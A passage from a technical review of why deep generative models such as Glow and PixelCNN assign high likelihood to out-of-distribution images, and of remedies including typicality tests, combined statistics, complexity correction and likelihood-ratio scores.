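The middle row uses the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of a value no greater than x, here x². Its slope is the density, so changing to this coordinate divides the density by itself. The result is 1 everywhere, and every input looks equally ordinary. The same method works for any strictly positive density in one dimension. In the last row, the coordinate x⁴ reverses the original ranking of inputs by density, although x and x⁴ carry the same information.

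In many dimensions, applying each coordinate's cumulative distribution function, conditional on the coordinates before it, flattens the density in the same way. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that transforming a single coordinate can give the inputs almost any chosen scores. Requiring the data to have a standard form doesn't help, because in two or more dimensions there is always a change of coordinates that swaps the densities of a chosen ordinary input and a chosen anomaly while leaving the overall distribution the same.

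They give a less contrived-looking example with coloured pixels. Most of the pixels are shades of near-black, and about one in a thousand is white. The white pixels stand out to a viewer, but they occupy only a thousandth as much of the colour space as the near-black ones, so their density is the same. A perfect density score rates them as ordinary and instead flags a few dark grey pixels that a viewer would hardly notice.

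The objection is mathematically correct, and it fits the finding in the previous section that detection improved or worsened when researchers computed likelihood on a network's features instead of pixels. It shows that density alone can't define an anomaly, but it doesn't predict which inputs will get high density in a given set of coordinates. The freedom to choose other coordinates doesn't explain why simple images repeatedly get high density in pixel coordinates.

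The objection in this form does not apply to language models, because they assign probabilities to separate strings of tokens rather than densities to points in a continuous space. Renumbering the tokens, or encoding the text in any other reversible way, relabels the strings without changing their probabilities, so there is no stretching factor. A milder version of the objection remains, as Le Lan and Dinh note, because somebody must decide which texts count as the same, for example by choosing how to divide words into tokens. The entropy identity holds for text as it does for images, with sums in place of integrals. A source that produces very repetitive text has low entropy, so its text can get a low score even from a model that fits it badly.

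The PixelCNN that Nalisnick and colleagues tested assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values, so it has no volume term for a change of coordinates to alter. It still assigned higher probability to images of house numbers than to photographs, so the choice of coordinates doesn't explain that result.

### Would a perfect model give house numbers any density?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that explanations based on perfect models understate the errors of trained networks. Their argument uses the support of a distribution, which is the set of inputs it can produce. They argue that sampling from the CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number, so the true density at every house number is zero and a perfect model would detect them all without error. Changing the coordinates wouldn't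 matter, because zero divided by a stretching factor is still zero. If they are right, any positive density that Glow assigns to house numbers is an estimation error.

The simplest error of this kind comes from a model with the wrong shape. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) fits a single bell curve to data in which values near zero are very rare, and the best-fitting curve peaks at zero. Kamoi and Kobayashi showed something similar with a flow trained on two well-separated clusters of points in the plane. The flow gave points in the empty middle an average log-likelihood of −4.87, not far below the −3.25 of real data. When they replaced the single Gaussian on the flow's codes with one Gaussian per cluster, the average for the middle fell to −40.11.

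A small error is enough to make a model prefer inputs it has never seen. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the true distribution spreads its probability evenly over a million items and never produces another 10,000 anomalous items. If a model moves 1% of the total probability from the real items to the anomalous ones, each anomalous item gets a probability of 0.01/10,000 = 0.000001, and each real item is left with 0.00000099. The model now assigns every anomaly a higher probability than any real item, although 99% of its samples are real. Its average log-likelihood on real data falls by only about 0.01, from −13.82 to −13.83. With 100 anomalous items instead of 10,000, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough, and the drop is about 0.0001. Checking the model's samples or its fit would not reveal errors this small.

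Entropy also matters in this example. The 10,000 anomalies have an entropy of 9.2 in natural-log units and a misfit of 4.6, which add up to 13.8, the same score as real items. Small groups benefit most from a small error because fewer items share the probability, so each gets more of it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that smooth images are such a group, since far fewer combinations of pixels make a smooth pattern than a textured one.

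They also showed that a network can learn to assign higher likelihood to clothing than to digits, although ordinary training doesn't produce this result. PixelCNN++ trained on clothing in the usual way had an AUROC of 0.097 against digits. When they trained it to raise the likelihood of clothing and lower that of digits, AUROC reached 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of new clothing images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. The experiment doesn't show how well the network would detect unknown anomalies, though, because it had seen digits during training.

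The argument is weakest in its claim about supports, which Zhang and colleagues accept nobody can test. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the faintest Gaussian noise to the photographs makes their density positive everywhere, including at house numbers. That is true, but the density there can still be extremely low. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level, and the nearest possible photograph differs from a given house number by ten levels in each of 3,072 values. The density at the house number is then e^−153,600 times the density at that photograph. Such noise satisfies Le Lan and Dinh's mathematical assumption but doesn't make Glow's ranking correct.

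Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that if the supports of the two kinds of image never overlap, a perfect model would have an infinite misfit on house numbers. Trained models show nothing like this, so poor fit is probably part of the cause. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute less of the problem to the networks. A different test succeeds on the same kind of model, which they take as a sign that a model can fail the likelihood test and still be well calibrated.

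Even when the supports overlap, a model that fits the data better isn't always better at detection. Zhang and colleagues showed this by treating a trained Glow model as the true distribution and sampling 40,000 training images from it. They trained a second, smaller Glow on these samples and deliberately stopped early. It fitted the samples worse than the original did (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45), but it was slightly better at detecting celebrity faces, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. They find this result odd and see it as a reason not to assume overlap for real datasets.

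Even a perfect density model would have the blind spots of any single score, described in the first section. For example, Zhang and colleagues take samples from a two-dimensional Gaussian centred on the origin and move each one along its circle around the origin until it lands on one diagonal line. Every point keeps its distance from the origin and therefore its density under the Gaussian, so AUROC is exactly 0.5, even though anyone could see that the samples now form a line. Detection can be guaranteed only if someone specifies which anomalies matter.

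### What the networks learn from pixels

Misestimation explains how a network could give high density to the wrong images, but not why so many networks give it to the same ones. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the reason in the flows themselves. They first prove that the training objective doesn't determine the density of images outside the training set. Given any density with a finite peak and any finite list of other images, there is a second density that has the same value on every training image and is as high as one likes on the listed images. Both densities score equally well in training, so which one a network learns must depend on its design.

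Normalizing flows such as Glow use coupling layers. Each layer leaves some pixel values unchanged and feeds them to a small network, which outputs a shift t and a scale s for each remaining value x. The layer then replaces x with (x + t) × e^s. Each s adds to the log-likelihood, so training favors large scales. But a large s also magnifies x + t, and the Gaussian that the flow uses to score its outputs gives large values low density. A large s therefore helps only when x + t is close to zero, which means that −t accurately predicts x. So an image gets a high likelihood when the flow can predict some of its pixels from the others.

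In the standard arrangement, a hidden pixel has visible neighbours, which usually have similar colours. A flow trained on clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well, although it had not been trained on digits, because a pixel surrounded by black is nearly always black. Kirichenko and colleagues then hid an entire half of the image at a time, so that neighbours were of little use. The flow could still predict the hidden pixels because its first layer stored information about the top half of the image in the bottom half, and its second layer retrieved that information to predict the top half.

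Blocking these shortcuts improved the ranking. When each layer's small network had a bottleneck too narrow to copy its input, the flow trained on clothing gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing. The same change reduced the problem for the flow trained on celebrity faces, but house numbers still got a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

Changing the input helped more. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on 1,792 features from an image classifier instead of 3,072 pixel values. AUROC came close to 1 for the models trained on faces and on house numbers. For the model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against house numbers, it was 0.73, which is better than chance but well short of reliable. The feature space still has many dimensions, so high dimension alone can't explain the failure on pixels.

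Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, reached much the same conclusion by comparing Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and a large general collection of small images. The training data barely affected how the models ranked images, with rank correlations above 0.96 for every pair of models. A crude measure built only from the difference between each pixel and the average of its neighbours also correlated with Glow's likelihood at above 0.83.

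They then separated the content of images from their fine texture. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength and a position, and the positions carry most of the recognisable shapes. The researchers combined the strengths from one image with the positions from another. The result looked more like the second image, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with the first image's likelihood and less than 0.05 with the second's.

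Two further experiments link the fault to the design of the network. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's usual convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels, with layers that connect every pixel to every other. Trained on images of clothing, the new model fitted much worse than the convolutional version, at 4.8 bits per dimension compared with 2.9, but its AUROC for detecting digits was 0.81, compared with 0.15. They also split the likelihood of a standard Glow into the contributions from each stage of processing. Using only the contribution from the last stage, which handles the coarse content of the image, raised AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers from 0.088 to 0.929. AUROC against CIFAR-100, whose photographs differ from CIFAR-10's mainly in what they depict, rose only from 0.517 to 0.600.

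Osada and colleagues object that the design of flows can't be the sole cause, since PixelCNN has the same fault. Diffusion models have it too. But the objection applies only to the details about coupling layers. PixelCNN also predicts each pixel from earlier ones, and nearby pixels are the most useful for this. The single-image training experiment by Lu, Hao and Chen in the previous section supports the more general claim that a network's design and training favour predictable images whatever the data.

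### High density, almost no probability

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, found that a flow trained on clothing gives digits a notably higher likelihood than its own samples, yet it only ever generates clothing. The explanation must again involve volume. They propose that the region of high density around simple images is extremely thin, so the model almost never samples from it.

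They illustrate this with a model of points in three dimensions, made of two Gaussian clouds far apart. The first is a flat disc, with width 1 in two directions and a tiny width ε in the third, and it holds nearly all of the probability. The second is a needle, with width 1 in one direction and ε in the other two, and it holds only a tiny share δ. The density at the centre of a cloud is its share of the probability divided by a quantity proportional to the product of its widths. This product is ε for the disc and ε² for the needle, so the needle's central density is about δ/ε times the disc's. If δ is one in a million and ε is one in a billion, the needle is 1,000 times denser at its centre, even though only one sample in a million comes from it.

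A point's local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which one can move from it without leaving the dense region, which is 2 in the disc and 1 in the needle. Simple images vary in few directions, so a model can cover them with a needle-like region that has high density but contains almost no probability. Complex images vary in many directions, and covering them with high density would take so much volume, and hence so much probability, that the model would start to generate them. This explains why static and traffic signs don't gain the same advantage over CIFAR-10 photographs that house numbers do.

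Kamkari and colleagues turned the explanation into a test that accepts an image as ordinary only if both its likelihood and its local dimension are high. House numbers should fail because their local dimension is low, and static should fail because its likelihood is low. The dimension has to be estimated from the model itself, since there are no samples near the strange images. For diffusion models they use an existing estimator, which adds a little noise to the image many times and records the direction in which the model would move each noisy copy to make it more probable. These directions point back towards the thin region around the image, so the number of independent directions among them is the number of dimensions that the region lacks. Subtracting this number from the total number of dimensions gives the local dimension. In their experiments the test equalled or beat the best earlier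 detectors built on the same flows and diffusion models, and it needs no training data beyond the original model's.

The test depends on strange images having a lower local dimension, but some unlikely inputs don't. At the origin of the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the density and the local dimension are both at their maximum, so the test would accept a vector of zeros. The needle is dense but lacks some dimensions, while the dense region around the origin has all of them but is tiny compared with the shell where the samples fall. An input in either region can have a high density and still be unlikely.

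### Which explanations are compatible?

Most of these accounts describe the same failure at different levels. The entropy identity is arithmetic, so any correct explanation has to agree with it. The identity doesn't explain why the misfit on house numbers isn't larger. The work on flows attributes this to the network predicting pixels from their neighbours, which it does nearly as well on house numbers as on photographs. The thin regions described by Kamkari and colleagues are one form that misestimation can take, and they cite the work on local pixel structure to explain why simple images lie in these regions. The curvature argument is rougher, and applies only to the extent that a single Gaussian approximates the model well.

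The explanations disagree about whether a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would still assign high density to house numbers. The curvature argument implies that it could, and so does the entropy argument unless the supports are separate. Zhang and colleagues say that it wouldn't. For these datasets they seem more likely to be right, because the true distribution of photographs of ten kinds of object seems unlikely to give house numbers a density anywhere near that of dogs and trucks. The experiments support them less decisively. Both the network trained against digits and the fully connected Glow ranked digits better than their standard counterparts did, but fitted clothing worse. The misestimation view would be better supported if a model trained only on ordinary images both fitted them better and ranked the strange ones correctly.

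There is less reason to blame the network when the inputs are text. Real documents include forms, lists and boilerplate, and almost any string could turn up somewhere, so the supports of ordinary and strange text overlap. A page that has repeated one sentence twenty times will probably repeat it again, so even a perfect language model would give the next repetition a high probability.

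## Does testing for typical likelihood repair the ranking?

A model of CIFAR-10 photographs gives house numbers an unusual likelihood, but it is unusually high, so a detector that looks only for low values misses it. An obvious repair is to flag any input whose likelihood is far from the ordinary value in either direction. The justification comes from information theory, where the typical set of a distribution is the region in which nearly all of its samples fall. A sequence of N independent draws belongs to the typical set if

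|−(1/N) log p(x₁, …, x_N) − H| ≤ ε,

where H is the entropy of a single draw and ε is a small tolerance. In other words, the average surprise of the sequence has to be close to the average surprise of the distribution.

The coin from the previous section lands heads nine times in ten and has an entropy of 0.469 bits per flip. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, a run of 100 flips is typical if it contains 7 to 13 tails, which happens 76% of the time. A run of 1,000 flips is typical 99.9% of the time, and the probability approaches 100% as runs get longer.

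The most likely run, all heads, is not typical, because it has only 0.152 bits per flip. It is about 3.5 billion times more probable than any particular run of 100 flips with ten tails. But about 17 trillion different runs have ten tails and only one is all heads, so ten tails turns up about once in eight attempts and all heads about once in 38,000. Samples near the origin of a high-dimensional Gaussian are rare for the same reason, and the thin shell where the samples fall is the typical set.

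### The test step by step

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspected that image models behave like the Gaussian. A model trained on clothing had given an all-black picture the highest density of any image they tried, yet it never generated one. They turned the definition into a test for batches of M images:

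1. Average the negative log-likelihood of the training images under the model. This is the estimate of H.
2. Draw 50 batches of M images, with replacement, from 5,000 ordinary images held out of training. For each batch, record how far its average negative log-likelihood is from the estimate, ignoring the sign.
3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these 50 deviations.
4. Flag a new batch if its own deviation is above the threshold.

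The held-out images serve only to set the threshold. A model can fit its training images better than new ones, which would make a threshold set on the training images too strict.

In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, ordinary vectors score about 500 with a standard deviation of about 22. A two-sided threshold that flags 1% of single vectors accepts scores between about 442 and 558. It flags the vector of zeros, which scores 0, and a vector of 0.9 times the ordinary length, which scores 405. A one-sided threshold passed both. The two-sided test accepts only vectors between about 94% and 106% of the ordinary length.

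### Batches and single images

The table gives the share of OOD batches that the test flagged. NotMNIST is a collection of letters in many typefaces.

| Model and training data → OOD images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST → MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST → NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST → NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
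| Glow, ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The false positive rate was at most 2% for the Glow models and between 3% and 5% for PixelCNN trained on clothing.

Large batches help because averaging M scores divides their spread by the square root of M but leaves the gap between the two groups unchanged. This works only if the whole batch comes from one source, and a monitor receives mixed traffic. Suppose a batch of 25 vectors from the Gaussian contains one with 0.9 times the ordinary length. Taken alone, its score is more than four standard deviations from the average. In the batch, it moves the average score by 3.8, which is less than one standard deviation of the batch average (4.5).

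The test failed on some pairs of datasets at every batch size. PixelCNN gave the letters almost exactly the same distribution of likelihoods as clothing. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even when each contained 150 images. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 photographs had an average likelihood closer to the training average than new faces did, so no threshold could reject the photographs and keep the faces.

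A monitor usually has to judge one input at a time. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) measured the AUROC of both scores on single images, using the same Glow models for each.

| Training data → OOD images | One-sided likelihood | Typicality |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 |
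| CIFAR-10 → ImageNet | 0.794 | 0.754 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 |

The typicality test removes the reversal for house numbers and does better than chance on every pair. But results vary with the model. With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that a two-sided test raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.16 to only 0.69.

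The typicality test can also produce a reversed ranking. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* reports that, for a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, the test reached an AUROC of 0.90 on house numbers but only 0.34 on celebrity faces. Testing images in batches of five raised the AUROC for house numbers to nearly 1.00 but lowered it for faces to 0.32.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the log-likelihoods of strange inputs tend to be closer to the ordinary average than those of ordinary inputs are. Suppose both groups have bell-shaped distributions of log-likelihood with the same average, but the strange group has half the spread. The AUROC is then (2/π) × arctan(1/2) ≈ 0.30. Batch size doesn't change this, because averaging over a batch narrows both distributions by the same factor. Something like this may have happened with the faces, which are more alike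 than the photographs in CIFAR-10.

Inputs can have the same average score without being similar. The average score is the sum of entropy and misfit, but the typicality test accounts only for the entropy of the ordinary data, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out. Strange inputs with low entropy and a large misfit can therefore have an ordinary average score. The test catches house numbers under Glow only because their misfit is too small to bring their average up to that of the photographs. A model that better distinguished house numbers from photographs would give them a larger misfit, which would raise their average score towards that of the photographs. The test would then detect them less well until their average rose past that of the photographs.

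### The price of a second tail

A two-sided threshold divides its false positives between the two ends of the distribution. If the limit is 1%, about half goes to inputs with unusually high likelihood, leaving about 0.5% for inputs with unusually low likelihood. The upper threshold on the anomaly score therefore has to rise, and the monitor misses some inputs that a one-sided threshold would catch.

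For the Gaussian, the two-sided test raises the upper threshold from about 553 to about 558. A vector of 1.1 times the ordinary length scores 605, so both tests catch it. The two-sided test catches fewer of the subtler cases. If a source produces values with a standard deviation of 1.05 instead of 1, the one-sided test catches about 46% of its vectors and the two-sided test about 39%.

The same loss occurs with real images. In Morningstar and colleagues' results, the two-sided test lowered AUROC wherever the one-sided score had already worked well, for example from 0.914 to 0.848 for faces under the CIFAR-10 model. Wang and colleagues saw a fall from 0.88 to 0.77 for the same pair with PixelCNN++. With one of their VAEs, AUROC for faces fell from 0.64 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

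The extra false alarms also fall on ordinary pictures with uniform backgrounds. Morningstar and colleagues found that, of the CIFAR-10 photographs the typicality test rated as strangest, some had uniform backgrounds and others had noisy ones. A one-sided test would not have flagged those with uniform backgrounds.

A developer need not split the budget evenly between the two tails. In the Gaussian example, a lower threshold of about 434 would flag only 0.1% of ordinary vectors and still catch the vector that scores 405, leaving 0.9% for the upper tail. Choosing a good split requires some idea of which strange inputs to expect and how far below the ordinary range they will score.

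### An impossible input with a typical likelihood

A vector of 1,000 ones has a squared length of exactly 1,000, so under the Gaussian it scores 500, the average for ordinary vectors. The scores of ordinary samples typically differ from that average by about 18, so by the typicality test this vector is more typical than nearly all of them. Yet the Gaussian would never produce 1,000 equal values. Even the chance that all of them are positive is only 1 in 2^1,000.

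The test accepts this vector because it checks only how far the vector is from the origin. Real samples lie in the shell at that distance, but they are spread over it in all directions, and the likelihood doesn't depend on direction. Wang and colleagues give a related example for data that a model has converted into independent values. The first two values are random, except that their squares add up to 2, and every later pair repeats them. The average square is exactly 1, as it should be, so the typicality test can't detect the repetition.

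Their alternative, a white noise test, checks for the repetition directly. An autoregressive model predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. On ordinary images the prediction errors should be uncorrelated, so the test adds up the squared correlations between errors at various distances apart and flags images with a high total. With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 0.83 for house numbers and 0.97 for faces, better than the two-sided likelihood test on both.

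If we treat the values of each Gaussian vector as the errors, the white noise test catches the vector of ones, because its values are perfectly correlated at every distance. But it passes the vector of zeros, since every product of two zeros is zero. The typicality test does the reverse, catching the zeros and passing the ones. These results suggest using more than one statistic.

### Combining several statistics

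Morningstar and colleagues extend the typicality test to several statistics with a method called density of states estimation (DoSE). For each statistic, they fit a smooth curve that shows how common each value is among the training images. A new image counts as strange if its values are rare, whether they are too large or too small. The simpler of two versions adds up the logarithms of the curves' heights at the image's values and flags images with a low total.

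For Glow, DoSE used the log-likelihood and its two components, the density of the code and the volume term. The typicality test did poorly on CIFAR-10 photographs under the model of celebrity faces because the photographs differed noticeably from faces in both components, but the differences largely cancelled in the sum. DoSE raised AUROC for this pair from 0.634 to 0.861. Under the CIFAR-10 model, its AUROC was 0.973 for house numbers and 0.976 for faces, so it also recovered the AUROC lost by adding the second tail.

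Testing for typical likelihood helped little with images that differ from the training data mainly in content. AUROC was 0.569 for CIFAR-100 images and 0.533 for upside-down CIFAR-10 images.

Misleading statistics harm an anomaly detector far more than useless ones. Morningstar and colleagues added 10,000 columns of noise to a detector that picks out images of digits from images of clothing, and its AUROC fell by only about 1%. Adding about 80 misleading statistics, whose values for the digits were always perfectly ordinary, lowered it by the same amount.

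*Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) uses two statistics that are available for any generative model whose gradients can be computed. The first is how far an input's likelihood is from the typical likelihood. The second is Rao's score test, from 1948, which measures how sensitive the input's log-likelihood is to small changes in the model's parameters. It takes the gradient with respect to each parameter and scales it by the usual size of that gradient on training data.

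To combine the two tests, they convert each result into a p-value, the share of held-out ordinary inputs with a value at least as extreme. Fisher's method then computes −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂) and compares the result with the distribution expected for ordinary inputs if the tests are independent. The correlation between the tests on ordinary clothing images was only −0.014. Two borderline p-values of 0.05 combine to about 0.017, which is stronger evidence than either alone. The method can also weaken a clear signal. A p-value of 0.01 combined with an uninformative 0.5 gives about 0.03, which a monitor with a 1% limit would not flag.

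| Model and training data → OOD images | Typicality | Score test | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++, FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 |
| Glow, FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.481 | 0.911 | 0.860 |
| PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.650 | 0.707 | 0.730 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.865 | 0.794 | 0.868 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.551 | 0.580 | 0.584 |

The combination usually did at least as well as the better of the two tests, but the second row is an exception. The typicality result in that row also depended heavily on how the model was trained. A second Glow, trained on the same clothing images with a different optimisation method, fitted new clothing images almost equally well (3.02 bits per dimension against 3.04), but the typicality test's AUROC was 0.699 rather than 0.481.

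Bergamin and colleagues use the Gaussian to show that the score test and the typicality test can each catch inputs the other misses. If the mean is the only parameter, the score statistic is the squared length of the sum of the inputs. A vector of zeros gives 0, which the score test passes and the typicality test flags. Two vectors of ones give 4,000, whereas two ordinary vectors would give about 2,000 with a standard deviation of 89, so the score test flags the pair, but the typicality test passes it. A single vector of ones gives 1,000, exactly the average for one ordinary vector, and both tests pass it.

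An extra statistic, such as the largest value, would catch that vector too. The largest of 1,000 ordinary values is usually about 3.2, and here it is 1. But changing one value to 3.2 and reducing the rest to about 0.995 keeps the squared length at 1,000 and makes the largest value ordinary too. DoSE and Fisher's method both end in a single number, so the proof from the first section still applies, and some distributions other than the reference will always produce ordinary scores. Jaziri and colleagues include typicality tests among the methods with this limit, and propose keeping the statistics separate so that a detector can also distinguish different kinds of strange input.

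### Is typicality also the explanation?

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed typicality as both the explanation for the reversed ranking and a remedy. They argue that images of house numbers lie in a region of high density that is too small for the model to sample from. Zhang and colleagues reject this explanation and blame errors in the model instead. They add that if the distributions of photographs and house numbers did overlap, no detector could separate them without error. This is true, but it does little to weaken the typicality explanation, because the unavoidable error could be far too small to notice.

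Their objection that the typical set is an arbitrary choice is harder to answer. Many regions contain nearly all the samples of a distribution. For the Gaussian, the smallest region that holds 99% of them is a solid ball around the origin, which is the region a one-sided threshold accepts. The shell also holds 99%, and its outer radius is less than 1% larger than the ball's, but in 1,000 dimensions that makes its volume dozens of times greater. Someone who wants to catch vectors near the origin has a good reason to prefer the shell, but that reason comes from an assumption about which anomalies matter rather than from the distribution.

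Wang and colleagues got the same reversal from a single multivariate Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 pixels, so the failure isn't peculiar to deep networks. House-number images had an AUROC of 0.02 with the one-sided score and 0.76 with the two-sided one. But a Gaussian is a very poor model of photographs, and the result is equally compatible with misestimation.

Another of their experiments avoids that problem by using images from a VAE as the ordinary data, so the true density is approximately known. They made outliers by setting half of the VAE's hidden code to zero. These outliers had a higher density than ordinary images, and a PixelCNN++ trained on the ordinary images correctly gave them a higher likelihood. A model can therefore be right to assign high density to strange inputs. The experiment doesn't show whether this is true for house numbers, because the researchers designed these outliers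 to be dense.

One result from Nalisnick and colleagues counts against their own explanation. The typical set is defined using the model's entropy, which they estimated by averaging the negative log-likelihood over training images. When they averaged over images generated by the model instead, many results barely changed, but some became much worse. With the Glow trained on clothing, the test had caught every batch of 25 letters and now caught none. The two averages would agree for a perfect model, so the model's typical set must differ from that of the data. The test compares new inputs with ordinary data, so it can work even if the high likelihood of house numbers is entirely due to model error.

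Le Lan and Dinh's objection to density scores also applies to the typicality test, because the typical set changes with the coordinates. In coordinates that make the density uniform, every possible input has exactly the average log density, so the deviation is always zero and the test flags nothing.

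## Does correcting for the complexity of the input repair the ranking?

A two-sided test ignores the likely reason why house numbers get low anomaly scores, which is that they are simple images. Serrà and colleagues measure simplicity separately and correct for it. In theory, the complexity of an image is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, but no algorithm can compute that length in general. They use the length of the image after lossless compression instead. Dividing it by the number of values in the image gives a complexity estimate L(x) in bits per dimension, the same unit as the negative log-likelihood. The corrected score is

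S(x) = −(1/d) log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where d is the number of values and p is the trained model. A higher S means a stranger image.

Log-likelihood correlates strongly and negatively with input complexity, measured as compressed length under PNG. Across all the datasets tested, the correlation was −0.94 for Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and −0.96 for PixelCNN++. Used alone as an anomaly score for detecting house numbers, compressed length had an AUROC of 0.077, almost the same as that of Glow's likelihood.

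### The score as a ratio of two models

A lossless compressor is also a probability model of a kind. If no compressed file is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^(−length) over all possible inputs is at most one, so 2^(−length) can serve as the probability of an input. Call this probability c(x). Then L(x) = −(1/d) log₂ c(x), and the corrected score becomes

S(x) = (1/d) log₂ [c(x) / p(x)].

This score is a log-likelihood ratio between the compressor, treated as a general-purpose model, and the trained model. It is positive when the compressor encodes the image in fewer bits than the trained model does. If both models were equally credible beforehand, a positive score means that the compressor is the better explanation of the image. Zero is therefore a natural threshold, although a developer can also set one using scores from ordinary traffic.

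The table works through three images with invented figures, in bits per dimension.

| Image | Trained model | Compressor | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 3.5 | 5.0 | −1.5 |
| Plain symbol on a flat background | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Dense, unfamiliar texture | 7.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |

Likelihood alone ranks the plain symbol as the most ordinary of the three images. After the correction, both strange images get higher anomaly scores than the photograph, because the trained model compresses images better than the compressor only when they are the kind it was trained on.

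The correction removes the entropy term that caused the trouble in the first place. For any group of inputs, the model's average and the compressor's average both contain the same entropy plus a misfit, so subtracting one from the other gives

average of d × S(x) = D(q‖p) − D(q‖c),

which is the model's misfit minus the compressor's. A perfect compressor would have no misfit, and the score would then measure what an anomaly detector should. A real compressor has some, and it lowers the score of whatever the compressor handles badly. If those are the strange inputs, the detector can miss them.

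### Results on images

Serrà and colleagues report these AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, using the FLIF image compressor. The first column shows results for a two-sided likelihood test on the same Glow model.

| OOD images | Two-sided test, Glow | Corrected score, Glow | Corrected score, PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | 0.963 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.845 | 0.950 | 0.929 |
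| TrafficSign | 0.689 | 0.931 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.458 | 0.863 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.576 | 0.736 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.585 | 0.716 | 0.589 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The correction repairs the ranking for simple images while still detecting noise, and it does much better than the two-sided test on faces and traffic signs. It helps less with photographs that differ mainly in what they depict. With PixelCNN++, detection of CIFAR-100 is barely above chance, and the AUROC for TinyImageNet falls from 0.642 to 0.589.

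Some of Glow's figures are inflated because Serrà and colleagues again used the model's training images as the ordinary data. Against those images, even new CIFAR-10 photographs had a corrected AUROC of 0.618, where 0.5 is chance. Schirrmeister and colleagues object to this comparison. In their own test, with PNG as the compressor, Glow reached 0.754 on house numbers and 0.573 on CIFAR-100. The reversal was still gone, but the detector was far from reliable.

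### Training the reference model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replace the compressor with a second trained model. They were trying to recognise DNA from unknown bacteria, and found that the likelihood of a sequence depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C. That share varies widely among bacteria, but it doesn't identify them. They call such general statistics the background of an input, and try to cancel them as follows:

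1. Train a model on the ordinary data.
2. Make a damaged copy of the data by replacing characters at random, typically 10–20% of them.
3. Train a background model with the same architecture on the damaged copy.
4. Subtract the ordinary model's log-likelihood from the background model's.

The damage is meant to destroy the specific patterns and leave the general statistics. Suppose an input consists of a background part and a specific part, generated independently. Each model's log-likelihood is then the sum of one term for each part. If both models capture the background equally well, the background terms cancel when one log-likelihood is subtracted from the other, and only the specific part affects the score.

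In the DNA experiment, the ordinary data were sequences of 250 letters from ten classes of bacteria, and the strange data came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. The ratio raised AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755. Detection also tended to be better for classes genetically farther from the known ones (correlation 0.57), which is useful evidence because genetic distance doesn't depend on the score. On images, with PixelCNN++, AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for telling digits from clothing and from 0.095 to 0.930 for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. Ren and colleagues used other OOD data to choose the amount of damage, but they found that simulated data could also be used.

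The reference can also be a model of images in general. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained one on 80 Million Tiny Images, a very broad collection, and compared several references for the same Glow detectors.

| Reference subtracted | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | SVHN → CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.088 | 0.983 |
| PNG | 0.754 | 0.744 |
| Glow, general images | 0.939 | 1.000 |
| PixelCNN++, general images | 0.166 | 1.000 |

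In the last column, the plain score already worked, and correcting it with PNG lowered AUROC from 0.983 to 0.744. Serrà and colleagues saw no such loss on random noise, which both the plain and the corrected score detected perfectly. The three comparisons by Ren and colleagues all used data on which plain likelihood did poorly.

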